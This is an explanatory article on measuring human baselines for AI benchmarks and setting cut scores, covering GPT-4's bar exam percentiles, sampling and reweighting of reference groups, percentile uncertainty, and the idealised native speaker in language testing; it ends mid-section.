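# Human baselines for AI benchmarks and the setting of expert-level cut scores

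## Two ways to read a score: rank among people and distance from a standard

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as an AI system. Developers rely on human baselines when they report that a system works at "human level" or "expert level" on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. A cut score is a point on a score scale that separates one level of ability from the next, such as pass from fail. Examiners in schools, licensing bodies and language testing have worked on formal procedures for setting cut scores since the 1950s. They needed these procedures because a count of correct answers means little until someone compares it with other people's scores or with a description of what the test taker should be able to do. The two comparisons can give very different impressions of the same performance.

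### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's scores on a series of exams written for people. The result that drew the most attention was 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, the licensing test for new lawyers in most US states. OpenAI put that score at about the 90th percentile, meaning roughly nine in ten test takers score lower. The older GPT-3.5 had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. OpenAI described GPT-4's results on most of the exams as "human-level performance".

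Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), who ran the test, give a fuller account in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. Human candidates spend twelve hours over two days on 200 multiple-choice questions (worth 200 points), six essays (120 points) and two practical tasks such as drafting a legal memo (80 points). GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against an average of 68 percent for people, and its written answers averaged 4.2 out of 6. Its total score was about 297 out of 400.

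Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could not find a source for the percentile. OpenAI had cited official score distributions for its percentiles, but none of them covered the bar exam, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, did not release percentiles for it. The best lead was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, who had used a chart "from a recent exam administration". The best-known charts of that kind came from Illinois, which published them for its own, similar exam until 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

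February test-takers are unrepresentative because most have already failed the exam in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-timers. Martínez found that GPT-4 dropped to about the 68th percentile on the latest July chart. About 23 percent of July test-takers nationally are repeat takers, so he also estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-timers alone. He assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve, took the mean (287.6) from NCBE data and worked out the spread from New York pass rates. That put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile.

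He then dropped everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. On his figures 31 percent of first-timers score below 270 and 62 percent score below GPT-4. The 31 percent in between make up about 45 percent of those who pass, so GPT-4 lands at about the 45th percentile among people who qualify as lawyers. (The abstract of the paper gives the 48th, which is the figure in his conversion table for a score of 300.)

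| Comparison group in Martínez | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

These are estimates, and the lower two rows assume a bell curve, but national figures for 2023 confirm the gap between the months. *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, a statistics page in NCBE's magazine, *The Bar Examiner*, reports average scores of 260.9 for February and 281.8 for July. Interpolating within its ten-point bands places a score of 298 at about the 90th percentile in February and the 66th in July.

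The pass marks did not change with the month or the comparison group. States and other jurisdictions set their own, and in 2023 they required between 260 and 273 points. GPT-4's score was high enough to pass in all of them.

### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced readings

Testing specialists call a percentile norm-referenced because it ranks a score within a group of people. A pass mark is criterion-referenced because it compares a score with a described level of ability, regardless of how many other people reach that level. The distinction goes back to a 1963 article by Robert Glaser, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh. During the Second World War, according to ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees with methods that mainly compared them with one another. He later questioned whether such methods suit effective teaching. Even if every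 trainee has learned the job, a ranking still puts some in the bottom half, and it doesn't show that they can do the job too.

If bar examiners failed the bottom third of candidates at every sitting, the pass mark would depend on who else took the exam. On the 2023 national figures, it would have been about 250 in February and about 270 in July, so a candidate with 260 points would have passed in February but failed in July. A criterion-referenced exam has no such quota. Schwartz (2025), who directs NCBE's work on test statistics, calls the new version of the bar exam criterion-referenced because it has no predetermined pass rate.

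In practice the two readings are not wholly independent. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie point out that ideas of what people should do depend on what people can do, and that nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes. A group's performance is used here to check whether a standard is realistic, but the standard does not change each time a different group takes the test.

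OpenAI's use of the phrase "human-level" relied on percentiles, and a percentile is incomplete without the name of a group. The reference group is the people actually tested, and the reference population is the wider set of people they are supposed to represent. For GPT-4, the plausible reference populations ranged from everyone who sits the exam to qualified lawyers, and the choice between them changed its percentile by some 45 points. The pass was a more reliable finding but also a more modest one, since the pass mark represents the minimum that the public may expect of a beginner, not expertise. Whether it means the same thing for a machine as for a law graduate is a further question.

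### The description and the number

A pass mark should be tied to a description of the competence it represents. Kane (2002), in *Practice-Based Standard Setting*, separates the performance standard, which describes the required competence in words, from the passing score, which is the point on the score scale that represents it. "Cut score" is the more general name for that point, since a test can divide people into more than two levels. Usage varies, and Hambleton (1999), for instance, uses "performance standard" for the point on the scale itself.

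The NextGen UBE, the new bar exam, illustrates the difference between a performance standard and a cut score. In 2025 a group of lawyers, judges and law teachers set out the performance standard by describing a candidate who only just deserves a license. According to Schwartz, this person knows the core legal concepts, can spot the significant issues in a case, can do basic research and writes at a functional level, but may still need guidance with complex analysis and professional judgment. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) recommends a corresponding cut score between 610 and 620 on a scale from 500 to 750.

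Separating the performance standard from the cut score makes it easier to see which one people disagree about. In Kane's lifeguard example, most people accept that a lifeguard must be able to swim out and bring back an unconscious person, but they may still argue about the distance, the speed and the person's weight. He regards that uncertainty as tolerable. A vague performance standard is worse, because it leaves no basis for choosing even an approximate cut score. "Expert level" is vague in this way if it comes with no account of what an expert can do.

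A cut score can also change while everyone's ability stays the same. When the US National Institutes of Health lowered its threshold for overweight in 1998, 29 million Americans were newly classified as overweight although their weight had not changed. In March 2024, Washington State lowered the pass mark for its bar exam from 270 to 266 and applied the change to exams taken as far back as February 2023. Readers told that an AI system has "reached" expert level therefore need to know whether the system improved or someone lowered the cut score.

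### Chance error in scores, averages and cut scores

Even with the comparison group and cut score settled, a score depends partly on luck. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) uses "reliability" to mean the consistency of scores over repetitions of the same measurement. A person who takes two equivalent forms of a test will seldom get the same score on both. Zieky and Perie explain that a test contains only a sample of the questions examiners could have asked, that attention and lucky guesses vary from day to day, and that two trained graders may score the same essay differently.

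The usual measure of this luck for a single test taker is the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the scores that one person would get over many repetitions. Examiners estimate it as

SEM = s × √(1 − r)

where s is the standard deviation of all the test takers' scores and r is the reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 for pure chance to 1 for perfect consistency. If s is 10 points and r is 0.84, the standard error is 4 points. Harvill (1991), in *Standard Error of Measurement*, covers its use in drawing bands around scores and in judging the difference between two of them. On California's bar exam, which has its own scale, one standard error is 40 points. According to Daily Journal's *The bar exam experimental study*, the state automatically regrades candidates who first score 1,350 or more but miss the pass mark of 1,390, so the regrading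 zone is exactly one standard error wide.

Chance error affects the two readings differently. In July 2023 about 11 percent of candidates scored in the 290s, so a five-point error in GPT-4's score would have shifted its July rank by five or six percentile points, but it would still have passed. For a candidate who scored 268 in a state with a pass mark of 270, the same error would determine whether that person could practice law.

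An average also has a standard error, which for the mean of n independent scores is s/√n, where s is their standard deviation. If 25 people average 70 percent on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of that human baseline is 3 points, and halving it would take 100 people. The same formula gives the uncertainty of a cut score that averages the opinions of several judges. In both cases the formula assumes random and independent sampling, and Cizek warns in *Setting Passing Scores* (1996) that people who assemble groups of judges often violate that condition. A small standard error also doesn't show that the right group was chosen. A million February test takers would have given a very precise percentile for GPT-4, but it would still have been about the 90th.

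A further complication is that a percentage correct depends on how hard the questions are. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, deals with this by placing people and questions (testers call each question an item) on one common scale. The simplest member is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between θ and b. For a person with an ability of 1, an item of difficulty 1 leaves a gap of zero, so the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent. On an easier item of difficulty 0 the chance rises to 1/(1 + 0.37), about 73 percent, and on a harder item of difficulty 2 it falls to about 27 percent. The three chances add up to an expected score of 1.5 out of 3. Examiners can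 use this calculation to convert between a level of ability and a number of correct answers, and to keep a cut score at the same ability when they replace the questions.

The model assumes that items keep the same order of difficulty for everyone, but that order may differ between people and machines. In Katz and colleagues' figures, people did nearly as well on torts (71 percent) as on any subject. GPT-4 scored 65 percent on torts, its second-worst result of the seven subjects, and 88 percent on contracts, where people averaged 70 percent.

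### Where standard setting came from

Standard setting is a documented procedure for turning a performance standard into a cut score. Early examiners often took a norm-referenced shortcut, such as failing everyone more than one standard deviation below the mean. Leo Nedelsky objected in 1954 that this defines a student's achievement as adequate only "relative to his class or to any other particular group of students". He wanted the pass mark to rest on the instructor's judgment of what a student ought to know.

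His method, as Cizek describes it, starts from an imaginary student on the line between a D and an F. For each multiple-choice question, a judge crosses out the answers this student would recognize as wrong and assumes that the student guesses among the rest. If a question has five options and the judge crosses out two, the student has one chance in three. Fifty such questions give an expected score between 16 and 17, so the pass mark is 17. The method can't represent a chance between 50 percent, when two options remain, and 100 percent, when one does. Judges tend to avoid 100 percent, which may be why the method often yields lower pass marks than others. In a 1971 textbook chapter, William Angoff described a more flexible method, now named after him, in which judges directly estimate the borderline person's chance of success on each question. By 1986, a survey of the field had counted 38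 methods.

Licensing bodies needed all this because they must pass or fail each candidate. According to *Standard Setting 101* (Kane and Kane, 2018), a passing mark that is too low exposes the public to incompetent lawyers, while one that is too high shuts out people who could have served clients well and makes legal help scarcer. Employers may also have to justify their requirements in court. Kane recounts that US judges threw out a number of height and weight requirements for police officers and firefighters because nobody had shown that they were related to job performance.

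Language examiners faced a similar problem and had to consider more than one cut score. A university may need better English from graduate students of literature than from graduate students of mathematics, so a single cut score may suit neither department. Zieky and Perie add that strong reading should not make up for an inability to speak, which supports a separate cut score for each skill. Ranking applicants would not show how much English each department requires or whether one skill should compensate for another.

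None of these procedures uncovers a true cut score, and critics have called the results arbitrary since the 1970s. Examiners aim instead for a defensible cut score, one that rests on documented reasons and evidence that a critic can examine. Zieky and Perie advise them to keep records as though someone will have to reconstruct and defend every step long after the participants have forgotten it. The same advice applies to a human baseline. GPT-4's multiple-choice result is defensible in this sense because Katz and colleagues published their methods and data, and when Martínez repeated the exercise fifty times he got 75.6 percent, against their 75.7. He could not reproduce the 90th percentile because OpenAI had not identified the people it was comparing the model with.

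## Choosing and sampling the population that "human level" refers to

Every comparison group for GPT-4's bar exam score consisted of people who had signed up for the exam. Most claims about human-level AI cover a broader range of tasks, so a system could be compared with more kinds of people. "Human" could refer to everyone alive, adults with a certain amount of schooling, people with a particular skill, or members of a profession. A system can outperform most of one population and almost nobody in another. Developers therefore need to choose a reference population before they recruit anyone, and the choice should depend on the claim they want to make.

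### Which claim each population supports

| Reference population | What a score above its median shows |
|---|---|
| Everyone alive | At least half of humanity, children included, would do no better |
| Adults with a given level of schooling | The system does better than a typical adult with that general education |
| Adults who have the skill in question | The system does better than a typical practitioner, amateurs included |
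| Credentialed specialists | The system does better than a typical person with professional qualifications |

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses the world population as its reference, which seems the most natural meaning of "human", but also points out drawbacks. The world population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so AI systems may find it easier to match than a sample of healthy, educated adults. Large countries such as India and China can dominate the results, at the expense of small countries and minorities. On specialized tasks, the comparison is close to meaningless. Most people in the world can't read English, let alone apply American law, so a system could beat the median human on the bar exam by doing little better than guessing.

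A schooling requirement excludes children and ensures some shared knowledge, but someone has to decide how much schooling is enough. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard, a phrase that could plausibly cover everyone with a bachelor's degree or only those with an advanced degree. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) reproduces US Census figures for 2022 showing that, among Americans aged 25 and over, 9 percent had not finished high school, 37 percent had at least a bachelor's degree and 14 percent had an advanced degree.

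For questions about work, a narrower population is usually more informative. For example, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists in the relevant field average about 70 percent, according to Romero and colleagues. A score of 80 percent would support the claim that a system answers such questions better than a typical specialist. It wouldn't show that the system can do a scientist's job, because the comparison is still norm-referenced and most of the job consists of other tasks.

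### Google DeepMind's two reference populations

The same ambiguity affects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". He gave no definition or test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried twice to define the term, each time using a different population.

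*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on a scale called "Levels of AGI". The lowest level for an AI system, Emerging, means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Competent, Expert and Exceptional start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and Superhuman means better than all humans. The percentiles for levels above Emerging refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing should be compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

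This rule prevents a system from earning a high rank by beating people who never learned the task. It also makes the result depend on who counts as skilled. A writer at the 90th percentile of everyone fluent in English is probably a good amateur, while one at the 90th percentile of professional novelists is exceptional. Morris and colleagues don't always compare systems with skilled adults. They estimate that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, performs at Expert level because its pictures are better than "most people are able to draw". The system might have ranked lower in a comparison with people who can draw well.

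Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues made the second attempt in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They propose testing AI systems and a large group of people on the same tasks, with the same instructions, response formats and tools. For each faculty, the system's position is the percentage of people it outperforms. The ten positions form a profile, so weak memory remains visible even if reasoning is strong.

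The proposal's reference group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high school diploma in the US). The sample is broad so that it captures the range of human ability, but it has an education requirement because the baseline is also meant to predict performance in real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire at school. The share of adults this excludes varies by country. Suppose a system outperforms 60 percent of adults who finished upper secondary school and 90 percent of those who didn't. If those who didn't finish make up 9 percent of adults, as in the US, including them would raise the system from the 60th percentile to about the 63rd. If they make up 40 percent, it would rise to the 72nd. The proposal doesn't say which countries the sample should represent.

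Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. The profiles are hypothetical because the paper contains a protocol but no human results. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post on Google's blog, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outside researchers to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps and offered $200,000 in prizes.

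Reaching the 90th percentile is therefore quite a different achievement in each scheme. On a legal reasoning task, the 2026 sample would consist mostly of people with no legal training, while the earlier scale would include only people who have the skill. The broad sample suits claims about general intelligence, and the skilled one suits claims about expertise.

### Sampling frames and convenience samples

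Researchers can rarely test a whole population, so they draw a reference group from a sampling frame, which is the list or other source they pick people from. A state's register of licensed lawyers would be a good frame for its legal profession. People missing from the frame have no chance of selection, however large the sample. Many AI researchers have no frame and use a convenience sample, which means they test whoever is easiest to reach, such as students, colleagues or online workers.

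*PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI systems playing a human character contradict themselves under questioning, has a human baseline of this kind. Its 63 participants came from snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. The researchers recruited in five waves and stopped once the results had stabilized. This is reasonable evidence that more recruits from the same networks would have changed the results little, but it doesn't show how people outside those networks would have performed. *PICon* acknowledges that the sample leaned towards Korean nationals.

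A much larger study accompanied *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle-like games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that 458 members of the public came to a testing center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. Each received about $130 plus $5 for every game they solved. They varied in age, education, income and occupation, but ARC Prize did not select them to match any population. In practice, the sampling frame was people who could get to the center and were willing to spend 90 minutes there. Around ten people tried each game, and the foundation calls these groups "small" and "uncontrolled".

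The main human result was that people can solve 100 percent of the games. ARC Prize counted a game as solvable if at least two people completed it. For the 25 public games, its figures add up to 342 attempts, of which 145 (42 percent) ended in a complete solution. The 100 percent figure therefore means that each game is within reach of some ordinary people, even though most attempts at the public games failed. A reader who sees "humans: 100 percent" next to a model's score could easily take it for the performance of an average person.

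An earlier set of ARC puzzles had a similar problem. Two people scored 97 and 98 percent on its private tasks, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that there is no public information on who they were. An independent team tested 1,729 online workers on two public sets of tasks, and the workers averaged 76 percent on one and 64 percent on the other. The tasks were different, so the gap may not be due entirely to who was tested. Even so, a model scoring 85 percent would have been well below or well above human level, depending on the baseline.

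Some of this confusion is easy to prevent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. With these details, readers can at least judge which population a sample might represent.

### Reweighting a lopsided sample

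If researchers know how a sample differs from the reference population, they can correct for part of the difference through post-stratification. They divide participants into groups (strata), calculate each group's average and weight it by the group's share of the population instead of its share of the sample.

Suppose 80 percent of a sample are university graduates, who average 75 points on a benchmark, and the other 20 percent average 55. The raw human baseline is

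0.80 × 75 + 0.20 × 55 = 71

If graduates make up only 40 percent of the reference population, which is close to their share of American adults, the baseline becomes

0.40 × 75 + 0.60 × 55 = 63

No one's score has changed, but a model with 67 points has gone from below the human average to above it.

Reweighting usually makes the estimate less precise. If the sample contains 100 people and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error rises from 1.5 points for the raw average to 2.1 for the reweighted one. This happens because the 20 non-graduates now carry 60 percent of the weight, so chance variation in their scores has more effect on the average. Post-stratification also assumes that the people tested in each group resemble the rest of that group. If the 20 non-graduates are all programmers who left university early, the baseline of 63 is probably still too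 high. Reweighting also cannot correct for a group that has no members in the sample, such as people without internet access in an online study.

### Estimating a world baseline with language models

Romero and colleagues try to fill in missing groups by asking large language models (LLMs) how untested people would have performed. They call this LLM-assisted post-stratification, which is a little misleading because ordinary post-stratification uses a measured average for every group.

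They start with questions for which human success rates are publicly available. The sources are:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science in grades 4 and 8
- ICAR, a set of reasoning tests in the public domain
- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of British adults who were between 40 and 69 when they joined
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions that 189 people in the US and UK answered

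The researchers drop questions that need a picture and score every answer as right or wrong. A language model then uses rubrics from an earlier project, ADeLe, to rate how heavily each question draws on each of 18 abilities and types of knowledge, from 0 to 5 or more. These ratings are criterion-referenced, since they do not depend on how many people solved the question.

The researchers then use a language model to extrapolate from the test results. In one PISA question, students received a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace and had to calculate his walking speed. Nineteen percent succeeded. The researchers give the model the question, the success rate and a description of the students, and ask it what percentage of the world's population would succeed under similar exam conditions, taking into account age, health, access to education, forgetting after school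 and cognitive decline.

They then convert the estimated percentage into a level of difficulty:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the estimated share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The walking question would be at level 0.72 if its 19 percent success rate held worldwide. For part of the analysis, the researchers add half a level to every question, which leaves the distances between questions unchanged. A logarithmic scale is useful at the top end, where percentiles bunch together. One person in a thousand and one in ten thousand differ by a full level, but by less than a tenth of a percentile point.

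The last step is to check whether moving up one level on the ADeLe rubrics means the same increase in difficulty for every ability. Romero and colleagues compare the rubric levels with the estimated world success rates and fit a separate base for each ability. The base is the factor by which the estimated share of people who succeed falls with each level. It is about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes a competent person, about 5 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. Without this correction, a system at level 4 in both volume and comprehension would seem equally impressive in both. Some of the fits are weak. For social cognition, the estimated difficulty even falls as the rubric level rises, probably because there were too few questions at the higher levels.

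### How far to trust the extrapolation

To validate the method, Romero and colleagues gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women, younger people or the students of a single country. The models then estimated the rate for everyone who took the same test, a figure the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the mean absolute error (the average size of the error, ignoring direction) was between 3 and 4 percentage points for the five models. On TIMSS it was between 12 and 16 points.

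The paper compares these errors with those of a baseline that uses no language model and assumes that the whole group performs like the subgroup. On ICAR, the baseline's average error is 0.068, and the models' errors were roughly a third to a half lower. On TIMSS, the baseline's average error is 0.129. Two of the five models did slightly better and three did worse. The models were also worse than the baseline at ranking the TIMSS questions by difficulty. Their estimates had correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, compared with 0.83 for the subgroup's unadjusted rates.

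The validation was also easier than the real task. The subgroup was always part of the whole group whose results were being predicted, and that whole group consisted of people who took the test. For ICAR, one of the two sources of data was a sample of nearly 97,000 people with an average age of 26, about three-quarters of them in the US and most of them students. The other consisted almost entirely of about 145,000 English speakers with an average age of 25. Predicting the results of groups like these from those of their younger members is much easier than predicting the results of all eight billion people. Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world, so the world-population figures at the center of the method are unverified.

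The models' estimates for the world population also differed from one another. Romero and colleagues compared each model's estimates with the success rates of the actual test takers. For ICAR, the average gap was about 17 percentage points for three of the models, 26 for a fourth and 34 for the fifth. Some gap is expected because the world's population differs from ICAR's test takers, but the models had the same information, and at most one of these answers can be right.

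Romero and colleagues stress cultural bias more than any other limitation. They warn that language models have Western and English-speaking biases, and that a supposedly universal scale could treat one culture's education as the norm. Their TIMSS results support this concern. In one cluster of countries, which included the US, England, Australia and Ireland, the models' estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the real results. In another, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, so the estimates were essentially useless for telling which questions were harder. The researchers interpret this pattern as a sign that the method fails predictably rather than at random. That may make the method easier to repair, but most of the world's people live outside the countries where it worked.

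There is other evidence for caution about using language models in place of people. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) describes AI agents that took the role of participants in published behavioral experiments. The agents sometimes missed or reversed an effect originally found in people, and sometimes got its direction right but its size wrong. Simulating a participant is different from estimating a success rate, so these results don't refute Romero and colleagues' approach. For now, though, their scale is better suited to showing roughly how rare an ability is than to deciding whether a system has passed the world median.

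### How precise a percentile can be

Even a perfectly random sample gives only a rough percentile if it is small, and samples of experts usually are. Suppose a model outscores 18 of 24 experts. It has beaten 75 percent of them, which suggests the 75th percentile. A different 24 experts would probably have given a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for proportions, is

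(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the proportion beaten, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 24, this gives 0.72 ± 0.16, so the interval runs from about the 55th to the 88th percentile. On the Levels of AGI scale, the model would qualify as Competent among these experts. Whether it is barely better than the typical expert or almost in the top tenth is impossible to tell.

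Even if the model outscored all 24 experts, the interval would start at the 86th percentile, below the Expert threshold of 90. When a model beats every person tested, the lower end of the interval simplifies to n/(n + z²). Such a model would need a sample of at least 35 people to put the lower end above the 90th percentile, and at least 381 to put it above the 99th. One of the profiles that Burnell and colleagues describe requires the 99th percentile on ten faculties at once.

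The Wilson interval covers only the uncertainty from which people happened to take part. Burnell and colleagues list three other main sources of uncertainty: the quality of the tasks, whether the tasks measure the intended faculty, and variation in an AI system's answers from run to run. Like the standard error, the interval also assumes random sampling, so it means little for a convenience sample.

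### Why "best human" is an unstable baseline

Some developers avoid percentiles and compare a system with the best person they tested. This sounds like a demanding standard, but its difficulty depends on how many people took part. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected top score rises steadily with the size of the group:

| People tested | Expected top score, in standard deviations above the mean | On a test with mean 70 and standard deviation 10 |
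|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 75.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 81.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 85.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 88.7 |

A model that scores 84 would typically beat the best of five people and lose to the best of ten, even though both groups come from the same population. A developer could therefore make "better than the best human" easier to achieve by testing fewer people. A larger sample makes an average more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it.

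The top score also varies more from one sample to the next than the median or mean does, because one lucky or unusually gifted participant can set the baseline. With ten people, the standard deviation of the top score is about 0.59 times that of individual scores, compared with 0.37 for the median and 0.32 for the mean.

ARC-AGI-3 scores players by how few actions they need on each level of a game. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player as the baseline, but matching that player could require luck as well as reasoning. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information to know which option was best, and a wrong guess made the lowest possible number of actions unattainable. ARC Prize switched to the median player so that a single very efficient run no longer sets the standard. According to AGI Society, by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was using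 fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels. That is strong evidence that it learns these games more efficiently than a typical participant in the San Francisco study, but it doesn't show how the model compares with the best human players.

Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest human score on every faculty. They note that this would be a somewhat stronger test than the 99th percentile, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The same difficulty affects Morris and colleagues' Superhuman level, which requires a system to outperform 100 percent of humans. It is reasonable to claim this in chess, because the strongest players are well known and regularly compete against each other. For most tasks, nobody knows who the best person is, and a sample of 20 or even 458 people is very unlikely to include them.

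## The native speaker and other idealised reference groups

Some claims about human-level performance are based on an ideal native speaker, expert or well-educated adult whom nobody has tested, whereas even a small or unrepresentative reference group consists of real people. A test maker describes the ideal person, puts that description at the top of a scale and assumes that people who fit it would score there. Language testers relied on an ideal native speaker for decades, and many of the problems this caused also apply to AI benchmarks.

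### The person at the top of the scale

The US State Department announced mandatory language tests for its diplomats in 1958. Federal agencies came to share a scale that runs from 0 (no proficiency) to 5, with "plus" levels in between. In the older wording of the Interagency Language Roundtable's *Language Skill Level Descriptions*, a level 5 speaker's proficiency is "functionally equivalent to that of a highly articulate well-educated native speaker". Well-educated native speakers fully accept this person's speech, including its idioms and cultural references.

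The preface narrows the group further. Unless otherwise specified, "native speaker" means a native speaker of a standard dialect. "Well-educated" does not necessarily imply a degree, but in cultures where higher education is common, people who have had it set the standard. Even with these qualifications, the description barely separates level 5, the top level, from level 4+. Proficiency at 4+ is "usually equivalent" to that of the same articulate, well-educated native speaker, except for an occasional slip or a weakness in idiom.

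The scale makes sense only if four things are true of native speakers:

1. They form a group that testers can define.
2. They perform alike.
3. They perform at the top of the scale.
4. Their performance is the right goal for everyone else.

### Who counts as a native speaker

Most people learned one language in early childhood and are clearly native speakers of it. The boundary is harder to draw for people who grew up with two languages or went to school in a language they didn't speak at home. An employer who wants native speakers of Italian and requires Italian citizenship would include naturalized citizens who learned Italian as adults. Requiring a full education in Italy instead would exclude someone who grew up with Italian parents in New York and attended an Italian school there.

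Scholars had attributed various traits to native speakers, such as fluency, social skill and an awareness of how their own speech differs from the standard. The linguist Vivian Cook argued in 1999 that, for each trait, some native speakers lack it and many learners have it. A monk who has taken a vow of silence, for example, is still a native speaker. On this view, people are native speakers of the language they learned first, however well they use it.

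Researchers can tolerate an unclear boundary if they choose a rule and apply it to everyone. The government scale has a more serious problem, because its definition selects native speakers partly for how well they use the language. Treating their excellent speech as evidence about native speakers in general would be circular.

### Native speakers on the TOEFL

The Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) measures the English of foreign applicants to American colleges. Angoff and Sharon (1970), in *A Comparison of Scores Earned on the Test of English*, gave it to 71 native speakers in their first year at a state university in the western US. (The Angoff standard-setting method is named after the same William Angoff.) The students' average on the English part of the ACT, an admissions test for American high school students, was only at the 29th percentile of college-bound seniors.

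On the TOEFL, however, the same students scored considerably above the average of 34,774 foreign applicants, in total and on each of the five parts. Their scores bunched near the top, with a tail of lower ones. 253 of the 270 items were easier for the Americans than for the foreign applicants. Angoff and Sharon concluded that the test was much too easy for native speakers. They saw this as a point in its favor, since its purpose was to distinguish among foreign students.

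The students' TOEFL and ACT English scores had a correlation of 0.64, so one accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the other. Angoff and Sharon took this as further evidence that the TOEFL does not make the distinctions the ACT makes. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because bunched scores tend to lower a correlation whatever the tests measure. Angoff and Sharon also found that the pattern of item difficulty differed between the two groups, and inferred that the items had a different "meaning" for each. That would undermine any attempt to place both groups on one Rasch scale.

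Clark (1977) repeated the study with newer forms of the test in *The Performance of Native Speakers of English on the Test of English*. His 88 native speakers were about to graduate from a college-preparatory high school program, and their scores also clustered near the top. Both studies were small, and neither included adults with little schooling. They show that the TOEFL was easy for native speakers, but not that every native speaker got everything right.

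Whether native speakers perform alike therefore depends on the test. The 71 students scored similarly on the TOEFL, which mostly tested things they all knew, whereas the ACT is meant to distinguish between native speakers. An AI system that matches native speakers on an easy test has matched them only in what they have in common, and its score is no evidence that it writes or argues like the most articulate of them.

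In *An Individual-Differences Framework for Comparing Nonnative With Native Speakers* (2019), the linguist Jan Hulstijn separates the basic language knowledge that all native speakers share from extended knowledge, which depends on how many languages people know and how much they have read, written and studied. He hypothesises that all adult native speakers can process everyday speech, although older people do so more slowly. If he is right, "native level" is a reasonable standard for following a conversation but a vague one for writing a report.

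### Native speakers below the top

The upper levels of the government scale mostly concern extended knowledge, so many native speakers should fall short of level 5. Testers' guidance implies this too. A chart from the University of North Texas lists well-educated native speakers as typical of level 3. It reserves levels 4 and 5 for "highly articulate, professionally specialized" native speakers and for learners who have spent many years working or studying in the culture.

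Brooks and Call (2021), in *Distinguishing Great from Brilliant*, report that government testers have trouble agreeing on what level 5, the top level, requires, and that the terms "native speaker" and "well educated" do little to clarify it. In practice, testers often look for flawless grammar, few fillers such as "um", rare words and plenty of proverbs. The FBI, where Brooks and Call work, gives 2,000 to 3,000 speaking tests a year, and about 1 percent of its examinees reach level 5. That figure covers all examinees, so it doesn't measure what share of native speakers would reach level 5.

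To find out whether these features matter, Brooks and Call took 15 recordings of English tests, five each from levels 4, 4+ and 5. Eleven raters ranked them and explained their choices. The rankings formed four tiers, although four speakers didn't fit reliably into any of them.

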